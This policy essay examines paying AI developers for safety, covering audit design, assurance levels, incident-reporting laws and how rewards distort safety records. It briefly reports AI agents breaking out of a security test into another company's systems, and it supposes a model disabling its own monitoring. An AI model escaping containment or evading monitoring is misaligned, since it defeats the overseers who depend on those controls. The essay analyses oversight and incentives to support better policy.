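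Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire this type of auditor. They randomly chose about half of the plants (233, according to 3ie, which helped fund the study) for a new set of rules:

- Each plant had to use an auditor that the trial assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, which covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
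- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how accurate these back-checks showed its readings to be.

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Back-checks at a sample of these plants showed that the auditors falsely reported pollution within the legal limit in 29% of their readings. Many of the false readings were just under the limit.

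Under the new rules, this kind of false report became 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80%. Auditors under the old rules also understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the new rules closed 50% to 70% of that gap. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules and not from selecting better auditors.

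Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, according to a survey of all the plants about six months after the last audit visit. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution because plants expected the regulator to act on them. A government that withheld $50 million after a bad report would give AI developers a similar reason to improve.

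The trial introduced all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues have weaker, non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped. A government that copied only the central pool would be guessing that the back-checks were unnecessary.

### Using Gujarat's rules for AI

Cost would not be a serious obstacle to verification. Suppose the government offers $50 million to each of ten developers, and a thorough audit or back-check costs $1 million. Ten audits and two back-checks would cost $12 million, or 2.4% of the $500 million on offer, and the government could deduct this from the payments.

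Besides a government fund, Brundage and colleagues suggest three alternatives to letting developers pay: insurers, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, and a levy on the whole industry. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because both have reason to want accurate findings. But an insurer mainly wants accurate findings about losses it covers. If the victims of a theft can't successfully sue the developer, its liability insurer has little reason to care how well the developer protects its model weights. Brundage and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend any of these options, though in January 2026 they wanted progress by the end of the year.

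Random assignment would be harder to copy, because it needs a pool of auditors who can all do the job. At the end of 2025, probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. An auditor drawn at random might know a lot about deceptive models and little about data center security. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for the parts it can't do.

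The small number of developers also makes it hard for auditors to be independent. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked equally for five frontier developers and nobody else would get 20% from each. Many AI experts also own shares in the developers. Excluding them all might leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from owning shares in the company under audit and require other auditors to disclose theirs.

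Back-checks need a measurement that a second team can repeat. A second team could check whether one employee can copy the weights without anyone else's approval. But two careful teams might honestly disagree about whether a model is deceptive. If their pay depended on agreeing, each would have a reason to give the answer it expected from the other. The second team would also have to examine the same version of the system, which the developer might have replaced before the team arrived.

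### Four levels of assurance

Even an honest auditor can miss what the developer doesn't let it see. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), based on how confident an auditor can be in its findings. RAND's security levels (SLs) instead describe which attackers a developer can stop, so a developer could have SL3 protections that an auditor had confirmed only at AAL-1.

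| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What it could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an ordinary interface, with safety filters on or off; the company's written statements | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Feasible |
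| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | The full internals of every model; any process or decision; all relevant staff | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
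| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, tests of the chips and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that leading experts don't know about | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

The paper's cost estimates are loose. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for audits. But they are fairly modest about what current audits can establish, which makes that part of the paper more credible.

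AAL-2 auditors assume that their samples are representative and that the developer isn't actively deceiving them. Suppose a developer stores copies of its weights in 200 places, ten of which are badly protected. An auditor that inspects 20 places at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one of the bad ones. A developer that stands to receive $50 million has a reason to steer the auditor towards 20 well-protected places, and if it succeeds, the chance falls to zero.

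Brundage and colleagues recommend considering higher assurance levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, and a large payment creates such an incentive. A claim about the whole company, such as that it has no undisclosed models, would need at least AAL-3. At that level, the paper also requires someone other than the developer to pay the auditor. AAL-2 might be enough for a narrow claim about a protection the auditor can test directly, as long as the auditor chooses the samples.

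The claim also has to cover more than the developer's public product. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, and think there have probably been many other thefts that the public doesn't know about.

### Findings that expire

An annual certificate is a poor basis for an annual payment because an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as that part changes. An auditor might review management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine new models when the developer trains or releases them, and use software to monitor settings continuously. A certificate would list the conditions it depends on and lapse if they changed.

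A government could then pay for each day the certificate was valid. At $50 million a year, or about $137,000 a day, a developer that let its protections lapse for 30 days would lose about $4.1 million, which would give it a strong reason to repair them quickly.

Requiring a new review after large changes would give developers a reason to hide them, so the auditor couldn't rely on developers to report changes. A developer might even postpone a useful security update to avoid a new review. Assessors have no agreed rule for which changes are large enough to invalidate a certificate, so the contract would have to specify this in advance. It would also have to let developers make urgent repairs without losing money.

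### What exists in late 2026

Developers and governments have introduced several forms of outside assessment since Brundage and colleagues' paper, but none was designed to support a payment.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff have access similar to employees' | METR can publish; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Evaluators generally rely on philanthropy and company payments |
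| Four assessors at OpenAI | Each works within an agreed scope | They can publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Likewise |
| Illinois law, from January 2028 | All necessary materials | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | The developer hires the auditor |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer and auditor negotiate it, because audits are voluntary | Verification organisations must report to the state each year | Usually whoever requests the audit |
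| Virginia's SB 384 | None; the law orders a study | None | None |
| White House Accord | Left to the companies | No duty to publish results | Each company hires its own auditor |

#### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Brundage and colleagues had suggested embedding auditors as a simple way to monitor a company continuously, which the top two assurance levels require. Anthropic compared the six METR staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but unlike a bank examiner, METR is there because the company agreed to it. The staff have employee-like access, which isn't the same as authority to inspect everything. Anthropic can't veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

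In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Having four assessors makes OpenAI less dependent on any one group's methods. But METR now has a role at two of the leading developers. If it lost its independence or made a mistake, both companies' assessments could suffer.

#### Illinois, California and Virginia

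Illinois has the only American law that requires audits of frontier AI developers, but it lets developers choose their own auditors. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the state's rules on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks. Since each developer writes its own framework, an auditor could confirm that a developer had complied with a weak one.

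DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also points out that the developer can redact the report before sending it to the state, for example to protect trade secrets or its cybersecurity. The state has no explicit right to see the full version. If Illinois paid developers based on these reports, it would be relying on documents that those developers had edited.

One remedy is to let the auditor comment on the redactions. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a federal rule under which evaluators would read a developer's full risk report and publish their view of whether the redactions were appropriate. The proposal, quoted in the California Assembly privacy committee's analysis, would also generally let evaluators publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review. METR had already done something similar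 for an earlier Anthropic report.

California's laws are mainly about who can call themselves a qualified auditor. AB 1405's register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813, which lost its liability reward before it passed, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating verification organisations. An earlier version would have created a commission to write audit standards and procedures for suspending auditors, but legislators removed the commission, according to CalMatters' record of the bill.

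The study ordered by Virginia's SB 384 has no effect on developers yet. In Congress, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have the federal government license the verifiers that large developers hire. Licensing would let the government remove bad verifiers, but developers would still choose among the rest.

#### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to adopt internal safety controls, set up a team to make sure they work, hire an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

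The Accord is voluntary. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) notes that the Accord sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. Gan doubts that it will slow the race between developers.

In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026 and to set minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), and they may start work a month before the companies settle the standards. The audits could still be rigorous, but a government shouldn't pay for a passed audit when the company chose the auditor, wrote the standard and can keep the result private.

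### What could support a payment today

A government could already pay for narrow, testable claims about protections. For example, an assessor could confirm that nobody can copy a model's weights without a second person's approval, or that hired hackers with a stolen password failed to reach the weights in a month of trying. The assessor couldn't reliably confirm that a developer has no hidden models or that a model will never deceive its users.

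The government would need better terms than any existing arrangement offers. It should choose and pay the assessor, receive the full report, and let the assessor pick its own samples and return unannounced. A second team should repeat some of the tests. METR's position at Anthropic is probably the closest match on access, and Illinois comes closest to making assessment a binding duty. Both still let the developer choose its assessor.

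A voluntary payment could secure these terms without a new audit mandate. A developer that didn't want to show the government an unredacted report could turn down the money. Any developers that valued their secrecy at more than $50 million would stay out, but the government wouldn't have to pay them.

### Would the money corrupt auditors or create more of them?

Payments for passed audits would bring a lot of money into a very small profession. Optimists think the profession needs that demand. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that California's laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. If a government set aside 5% of $500 million in annual payments for assessment, the resulting $25 million could employ about 83 people at $300,000 each, a large addition to a field of a few hundred.

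Demand for audits could grow faster than the number of people who can do them well. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit requirements could encourage auditors to "churn out" poor audits, and that asking for more than the field can deliver leads to corner-cutting. They suggest training academic researchers as auditors and accrediting people by specialty. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This new body could repeat some audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work.

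Large payments could also scare off honest auditors. A developer that lost $50 million because of an unfavorable report might sue the auditor, which earned perhaps $1 million from the job and may not be able to afford a long case. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow accepted practice, but the protection has to be narrow enough that victims of an AI accident can still hold someone responsible.

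The evidence from Gujarat supports both sides. Its audit requirement created a market in 1996, but by the time of the trial, auditors were selling reports for less than an honest audit cost. Demand alone had produced a profession that nobody trusted. Yet some of the same auditors became much more truthful once plants could no longer choose or pay them, which suggests that government payments do less damage if the government decides who hires the auditors before it starts paying. It should also offer only as many payments each year as qualified teams can check. If the field can do five careful audits a year and the government offers rebates to 20 companies, most of them will have to wait or accept a worse audit.

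## Do rewards for a clean record suppress incident reports?

An assessor can test a safeguard directly, but it usually learns about past incidents from the developer's own records. If a government pays for a low number of incidents, a developer can earn the money by having fewer incidents or by reporting fewer of them, because

recorded incidents = true incidents × share reported.

Suppose a developer has ten incidents in a year and reports 80% of them, so eight go on record. The government then offers a reward for a low count. The next year, the developer has nine incidents and reports half, or 4.5 on average. Recorded incidents fall by 44%, but true incidents fall by only 10%. The government would see the same record if true incidents had fallen to 5.6 with reporting still at 80%, or if they had risen to 15 with reporting at 30%. It can't tell these cases apart without separate evidence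 of what share of incidents the developer reports.

The regulator also loses information. It could study the causes of eight incidents in the first year but only four or five in the second.

### Surveys of workers

Most of the research concerns workplace injuries, and the evidence is mixed. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review by the audit office of the U.S. Congress, identified six studies of safety incentive programs. Two examined whether the programs were related to injury reporting, and neither found a relationship. One of them studied rewards for safe behaviour, such as suggesting improvements, which give nobody a reason to hide an injury. The other studied rewards for low injury rates, but it was a survey of nurses in two states and relied on their impressions of how often people at their workplace reported injuries.

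GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and officials, several of whom thought that rewards for low injury rates discourage reporting. They were most concerned about injuries that are easy to hide, large rewards, and schemes in which a whole team loses its reward if one member gets hurt. A $50 million rebate would put a developer's entire staff in that team's position. Researchers struggle to test whether rewards discourage reporting because they rarely have access to workers' medical records. According to GAO, the American workplace safety regulator, OSHA, had nevertheless barred rewards for low injury rates by September 2013 at employers in its programs that offer exemptions from routine inspections.

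*Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 1,020 apprentices in Illinois and the St. Louis area. On sites that disciplined injured workers, 24% of apprentices said that people reported injuries always or most of the time, compared with 48% on other sites. By contrast, apprentices on sites that rewarded individuals or crews for low injury rates were about 25% more likely to say that people usually reported injuries.

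This probably doesn't mean that rewards encourage reporting, because sites with rewards were also more likely to coach workers on safety, and their employers may have been better organised. Lipscomb and colleagues warn against concluding that the programs had no effect. One apprentice, describing how crews hid injuries, said, "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days."

The difference between rewards and punishments may also matter less for AI, because a developer that has budgeted for a $50 million rebate would probably see losing it as a punishment.

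### Missing injuries at Network Rail

Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railway tracks, provides stronger evidence that pressure for a clean record can suppress reports. British employers had to report both major injuries, such as most broken bones, and lost-time injuries, which kept someone from their normal work for more than three days. Network Rail and its contractors recorded about three lost-time injuries for every major one in 2005, but about one for every major one by early 2010.

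Directors credited better equipment and working practices. The rail regulator was suspicious because safer work should reduce both serious and minor injuries, and a broken leg is harder to hide than a strained back.

*Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011), by the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, estimated that two large divisions and their contractors had failed to report 500 to 600 lost-time injuries over five years, or 37% to 42% of the total. The estimate assumed that the true ratio had stayed between 2.7 and 3. Using construction's ratio of about two would cut the estimate by roughly half, although construction firms probably under-report too.

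Better evidence came after Network Rail explained the rules to its staff again in 2010. Recorded minor injuries hardly changed, from 835 to 801 over comparable 24-week periods, but the number classified as reportable rose from 32 to 82. Many of the missing injuries had therefore probably been recorded, but in a category that didn't count. Some managers had misunderstood the rules on light duties, but RSSB concluded that most of the under-reporting was deliberate.

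RSSB found no sign that directors had ordered the under-reporting. It didn't think bonuses were a significant cause, because injury rates affected them only indirectly. It blamed accident targets, league tables and contract requirements, along with reorganisations and insecure jobs. Some managers had to travel to London to explain each reportable injury to a director. Contractors feared losing work if they missed their targets, and Network Rail had suspended one from bidding in 2006, partly because of its accident rate. According to HRZone, the reviewers advised scrapping the targets and reconsidering an award, which came with mugs and fleeces, for accident-free years.

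A clean record brought the contractors more business, which resembles a $50 million rebate more than a mug does. The missing reports were also hard to recover. When Network Rail searched five years of its records, it added only 76 lost-time injuries to its published total.

### Insurance discounts and hidden claims

Under experience rating, an insurer adjusts an employer's premium based on past claims, much as Alberta does with its refunds for lower claim costs. After British Columbia introduced experience rating in 1986, workers made fewer claims for short absences and for injuries that needed only medical care. Employers may have prevented minor injuries or persuaded workers not to claim for them.

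Such persuasion is called claim suppression. An Institute for Work & Health briefing on British Columbia (IWH 2021) defines it as any employer action meant to discourage a worker from reporting an injury or claiming benefits. Under-claiming is when a worker decides, without any pressure, not to claim. IWH's *Claim suppression study in B.C. finds under-claiming of work injury* found this to be common.

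*Selected findings from the Institute from Work and Health Claim Suppression study*, a summary by British Columbia's union federation (BCFED), reports that of 194 injured workers who knew their employer had reported the injury, 72% received benefits. Of 351 whose employer had not reported it, 5% did. This gap may exist partly because employers are more likely to report serious injuries, which more often qualify for benefits. Workers' lack of knowledge also contributes, since 29% of those who had lost at least two days of work didn't know they were entitled to benefits.

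These figures don't show how much of the hiding was due to experience rating, because employers may also hide injuries to avoid inspections or keep contracts. But suppression clearly makes the discount unfair. IWH's *What is the extent and nature of claim suppression in British Columbia?* notes that employers who suppress claims gain an advantage over honest competitors. A rebate for AI developers with clean records could similarly pay the most to those that hid the most incidents.

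### Ways to protect reporting

#### Rewarding reports and investigations

A government could pay developers to report incidents and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. One apprentice in Lipscomb and colleagues' survey worked for a contractor that gave monthly prizes for reporting and correcting hazards. GAO found that policies requiring workers to report near misses were more likely to encourage injury reporting too.

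Paying a fixed amount per report would encourage trivial reports, and perhaps careless work that causes more incidents. Paying for the quality of investigations would be better. An assessor could pick reported incidents at random and check whether the developer found the cause, fixed it and warned others at risk. In the Canadian safety audits, low scores for investigating incidents were among the best predictors of serious injuries.

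#### Immunity for prompt disclosure

The United States has protected pilots who report their own mistakes since the 1970s, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it waives the fine or suspension, provided that the pilot:

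- filed the report within ten days,
- broke the rule by accident, and
- has no other violation on record from the past five years.

The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Investigators can use the reports to find hazards but not to measure how common they are, because nobody knows what share of incidents pilots report.

Lipscomb and colleagues describe a building project in Colorado that rewarded low injury rates but also penalised people for not reporting injuries. It recorded many minor injuries and few serious ones, which suggests that workers kept reporting. A government could similarly let an AI developer keep its rebate if it reported an incident promptly, and withdraw the rebate if it hid one. The assessor would still have to check whether the incident revealed a fault that justified withdrawing the developer's certificate.

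#### Finding incidents independently

Outsiders can estimate the share of incidents a developer reports. Suppose a developer reports five incidents in a year, and researchers, customers and victims independently discover four, two of which are among those five. This suggests the developer reports about half of its incidents and had about ten in total. But with so few incidents, the estimate is very rough. If the developer had reported just one of the four, the estimated total would be 20, and if it had reported three, the total would be about seven.

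The method also tends to make developers look more honest than they are. Incidents that outsiders notice are the hardest to hide, so developers are more likely to report them.

### What AI developers must report

California, New York and Illinois require developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the California law, lists four kinds:

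- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.
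- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition. The table compares the other main terms, using DLA Piper's descriptions of the effective dates, penalties and whistleblower rules.

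| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
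| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| First public summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

In all three states, the deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition leaves out incidents a payer would care about. If thieves copied a developer's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under the first category, and probably not under the others. A government that paid for "no critical incidents" could therefore reward a developer in the same year that thieves copied the developer's most dangerous model.

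The fourth category gives developers the most discretion. If an engineer found that a model had switched off part of its monitoring, the developer would have to judge whether the model had used deception and whether this materially increased the risk of catastrophe. With $50 million at stake, the developer would have a strong reason to decide that the model had merely made a mistake.

California's deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. In New York and Illinois, the deadline starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by leaving an investigation unfinished. But these rules don't require developers to look for incidents either.

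### Why a rebate would weaken the data

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the law's author, considers this narrow scope a mistake. A rebate based on the law's definition of a reportable incident would not have penalised OpenAI for the breach. Almost every developer would collect it almost every year, whether or not it was careful.

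A government could use a broader definition that included break-ins like this one, but it would then rely on information that developers largely volunteer. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had broken into, and AI firms' own disclosures. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the OpenAI breach, developers looked for similar incidents and found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed. If each discovery could have cost a developer $50 million, the developer would have had a good reason not to search. Requiring developers to repay past rebates after an incident would also give them a reason not to search.

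The threshold may change. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules in response to such incidents.

### Whether legal penalties are enough

Hiding an incident is illegal, but the current fines are far too small to offset the incentive that a $50 million rebate creates to hide one. A developer that reports an incident is certain to lose the rebate, while one that hides it loses the rebate and pays a $1 million fine only if someone finds out. Hiding the incident is therefore more profitable unless the chance of discovery is above 98%, or above 94% with a $3 million fine.

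Larger penalties could change this. Under the federal False Claims Act, a company that knowingly lies to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, or $150 million here. Hiding an incident would then be unprofitable if the chance of discovery exceeded one in three. The Act also gives whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, which makes discovery more likely. But it doesn't cover tax claims, so it would apply to a cash rebate but not a tax credit. It also wouldn't help if the developer had honestly failed to look for incidents.

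An unreported serious incident may be fairly likely to come to light, because many employees would usually know about it, and a scandal could cost the developer far more than the fine. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The annual audits in Illinois won't directly check whether developers report incidents, which is a separate duty. The fines in California and New York also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller developers of frontier models must report incidents too.

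To find out whether penalties are enough, a government would need to compare the share of independently discovered incidents that developers had also reported, using data from before and after the rebate began. If the share stayed the same, the penalties would probably be enough. Comparing states wouldn't work well, because the same few developers report to all three. Outside researchers couldn't calculate the share for each company, because the states' public summaries will be anonymous and combine all developers.

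Assessors could also stage incidents with the agreement of a few executives. For example, they could make an agent appear to leave its test environment and see whether staff reported it. Twenty staged incidents before the rebate and 20 after would usually be enough to detect a fall in reporting from 90% to 50%. But this would test only whether staff tell their managers, not whether executives tell the government.

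Researchers could learn more about rewards in general from an industry where harm is common. They could offer a rebate for low injury counts to a random half of several hundred construction firms, then compare the injuries each firm reported with hospital records. If reported injuries fell much further than hospital visits for work injuries, the rebate would be suppressing reports.

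## What can be paid for when the harm is rare?

Even if developers reported every incident, a clean record would reveal little about the risk of catastrophe. If a developer has a chance *p* of causing one each year, its chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest risk that a clean record can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately

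*p* = 3 / *n*.

Showing that a developer's risk of causing a catastrophe is below 1% a year takes about 300 developer-years without one, or 60 years with five developers. Ten years without a catastrophe would give the five only 50 developer-years, so each could still have a risk of about 6% a year. At that risk, there would be a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe in the following ten years.

A clean record is just as poor at distinguishing careful developers from careless ones. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 2% chance. Over five years, the careful developer has a 99.5% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 90% chance. If a government initially thought a developer was equally likely to be careful or careless, five clean years would raise its estimate of the chance that the developer was careful from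 50% to only 52%.

The 3/*n* rule also requires developers' risks to be independent and constant. If developers share a supplier or a training method with a hidden flaw, five of them provide less evidence than five independent ones would. The risk may also rise as models improve. Gan models an 18-month period of rapid progress with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and places three quarters of the cumulative risk in the last three months. In that model, the industry has about a 71% chance of a clean record for the first 15 months and, if it gets that far, a 65% chance of catastrophe in the last three. These numbers are illustrative, but under this pattern a payment for past safety could be largest just before a disaster.

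### Hidden risk can look like skill

Investors have a similar problem with fund managers. *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows that it is very hard to reward managers who beat the market without also rewarding those who can't. An earlier version, *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007), gives the example of Oz, a manager with no skill who starts a $100 million fund.

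Oz sells 111 options that each pay $1 million if an event with a 10% chance happens within the year, such as an unusually large rise in share prices. Each option sells for its expected cost, $100,000, so Oz now has about $111 million, which it puts into government bonds paying 4%. Nine times out of ten, the event doesn't happen and the fund ends the year with $115.5 million. If it does happen, Oz pays the option holders and leaves the investors with about $4.5 million.

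Oz charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above the bond rate. Over five years, Oz can expect to earn more than $19 million and has a 59% chance of closing the fund before anyone discovers the trick.

More generally, a manager can multiply a fund by any factor *x* with a fair bet that succeeds with probability 1/*x* and otherwise loses everything. Beating the market by 3% a year for ten years means multiplying the fund by an extra factor of 1.34, so an unskilled manager can produce the same record as a skilled one with probability 1/1.34, or 74%. Any contract that pays a skilled manager for that record, and never charges for losses, therefore gives the unskilled one at least 74% of the same fee on average. Some unskilled managers may sincerely believe they have found a way to beat the market.

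Penalties don't solve the problem in this model. Suppose each manager must deposit $10 million, which they lose if the fund collapses. An unskilled manager has a 26% chance of losing the deposit, an expected loss of about $2.6 million. A fee of $3.4 million or less wouldn't attract this manager, who would collect it only 74% of the time. But it wouldn't attract a skilled manager either, since they could earn an extra $3.4 million by investing the $10 million privately. Foster and Young conclude that managers can still game bonuses that are postponed or taken back, unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies.

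#### What carries over to safety payments

The main assumption also holds whenever a government pays for an absence of harm without inspecting how the developer achieved it. A developer that skips expensive safeguards saves money every year but accepts a small chance of disaster, much as Oz does. Developers can't adjust their risk as precisely as Oz can with options, but they don't need that much precision.

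The government is worse off than the investors in one respect, because no fixed rule ties a developer's savings to its risk. Oz must accept a 9% chance of collapse each year to beat the market by 10% a year, so the trick usually fails within a decade. But a developer might save $125 million by skipping SL3 protections while raising its yearly risk of theft only from 1% to 3%.

The argument against penalties applies less well here. Being good at safety doesn't help a developer earn more on a deposit, so a careful developer would give up only ordinary interest, and a penalty could deter careless developers without deterring careful ones. But if the deposit is $100 million and the yearly risk of losing it is 1% for a careful developer and 3% for a careless one, the careless developer's expected loss is only $2 million a year higher. The penalty would have to be far larger to justify $125 million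 of security work, and a developer can't pay more than it owns.

Foster and Young's remedy also applies to AI developers, since assessors can inspect a developer's safeguards as investors could inspect a fund's positions. The government then needs to know which observations predict catastrophe, and companies in other dangerous industries have chosen poor predictors.

### The Texas City explosion

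On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit that makes ingredients for gasoline. For over three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. An instrument showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling, and a separate alarm failed to sound. Liquid spilled into a pipe at the top, and the rising pressure opened three relief valves. The valves sent the liquid to a drum with a chimney open to the air, a design the refinery had used since the 1950s. The liquid then erupted from the chimney.

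The liquid evaporated into a cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum. It also injured 180 other people and caused financial losses of more than $1.5 billion.

BP had been rewarding safety at its Texas City refinery. Half of the bonus in the refinery's pay plan depended on controlling costs and 10% on safety, according to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the CSB, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents. For 2003 and 2004, the plan measured safety only by the rate of recordable injuries. In July 2004, managers told a senior executive that this rate was the "best ever".

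Other measures were getting worse:

| Measure at Texas City | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks and spills from equipment | 399 | 607 |
| Process safety tasks completed (target 90%) | 95% | 79% |

Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. The refinery's process safety manager said that the completion rate had fallen since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. Three workers died in 2004, yet BP's refining executives raised the site's bonus scores. They considered intervening further at the refinery but decided against it because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that its safety performance in early 2005 might be its best ever.

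The CSB concluded that the very low injury rate had given BP a misleading picture of process safety. Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls, which have different causes from explosions. A company can reduce falls with handrails and training while its pipes corrode. The federal workplace safety regulator made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

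Texas City is only one refinery, so it can't prove that injury rates never predict explosions. It did stand out at the time, though, and not only in hindsight. In 2004 it ranked 79th out of 82 American refineries for keeping its equipment available, and by August it accounted for over 90% of that year's losses from process safety incidents at BP's refineries. BP therefore had better indicators than the injury rate it paid for. These indicators might also have become less reliable if large bonuses had depended on them, since employees already tended to tick off safety tasks they hadn't done.

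### Safety bonuses after Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, nine of whom worked for its owner, Transocean. The company nevertheless told shareholders that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". The Securities and Exchange Commission asked the company to justify this claim, according to its reply (Transocean, 2011).

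A quarter of the executives' target bonus depended on two equally weighted safety measures. The first was the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which fell from 0.77 in 2009 to 0.74 in 2010. The company's staff worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so this rate implies about 150 injuries. Each of the nine deaths counted the same as a minor injury.

The second measure gave each incident points for how severe it could have been, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death. The deaths of nine employees could have added at most 270 of the year's 7,133 points. The disaster that killed them also caused a huge oil spill, but it barely affected either measure.

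The formula would have paid Transocean's executives 115% of their target safety bonus. The pay committee set the injury-rate part to zero because of the deaths but paid the rest, so the executives received 67% of the target. In 2009, the committee had cancelled their entire annual bonus after four deaths in separate accidents. After widespread press coverage, the executives said they would give their 2010 safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families, according to Dittrick in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*.

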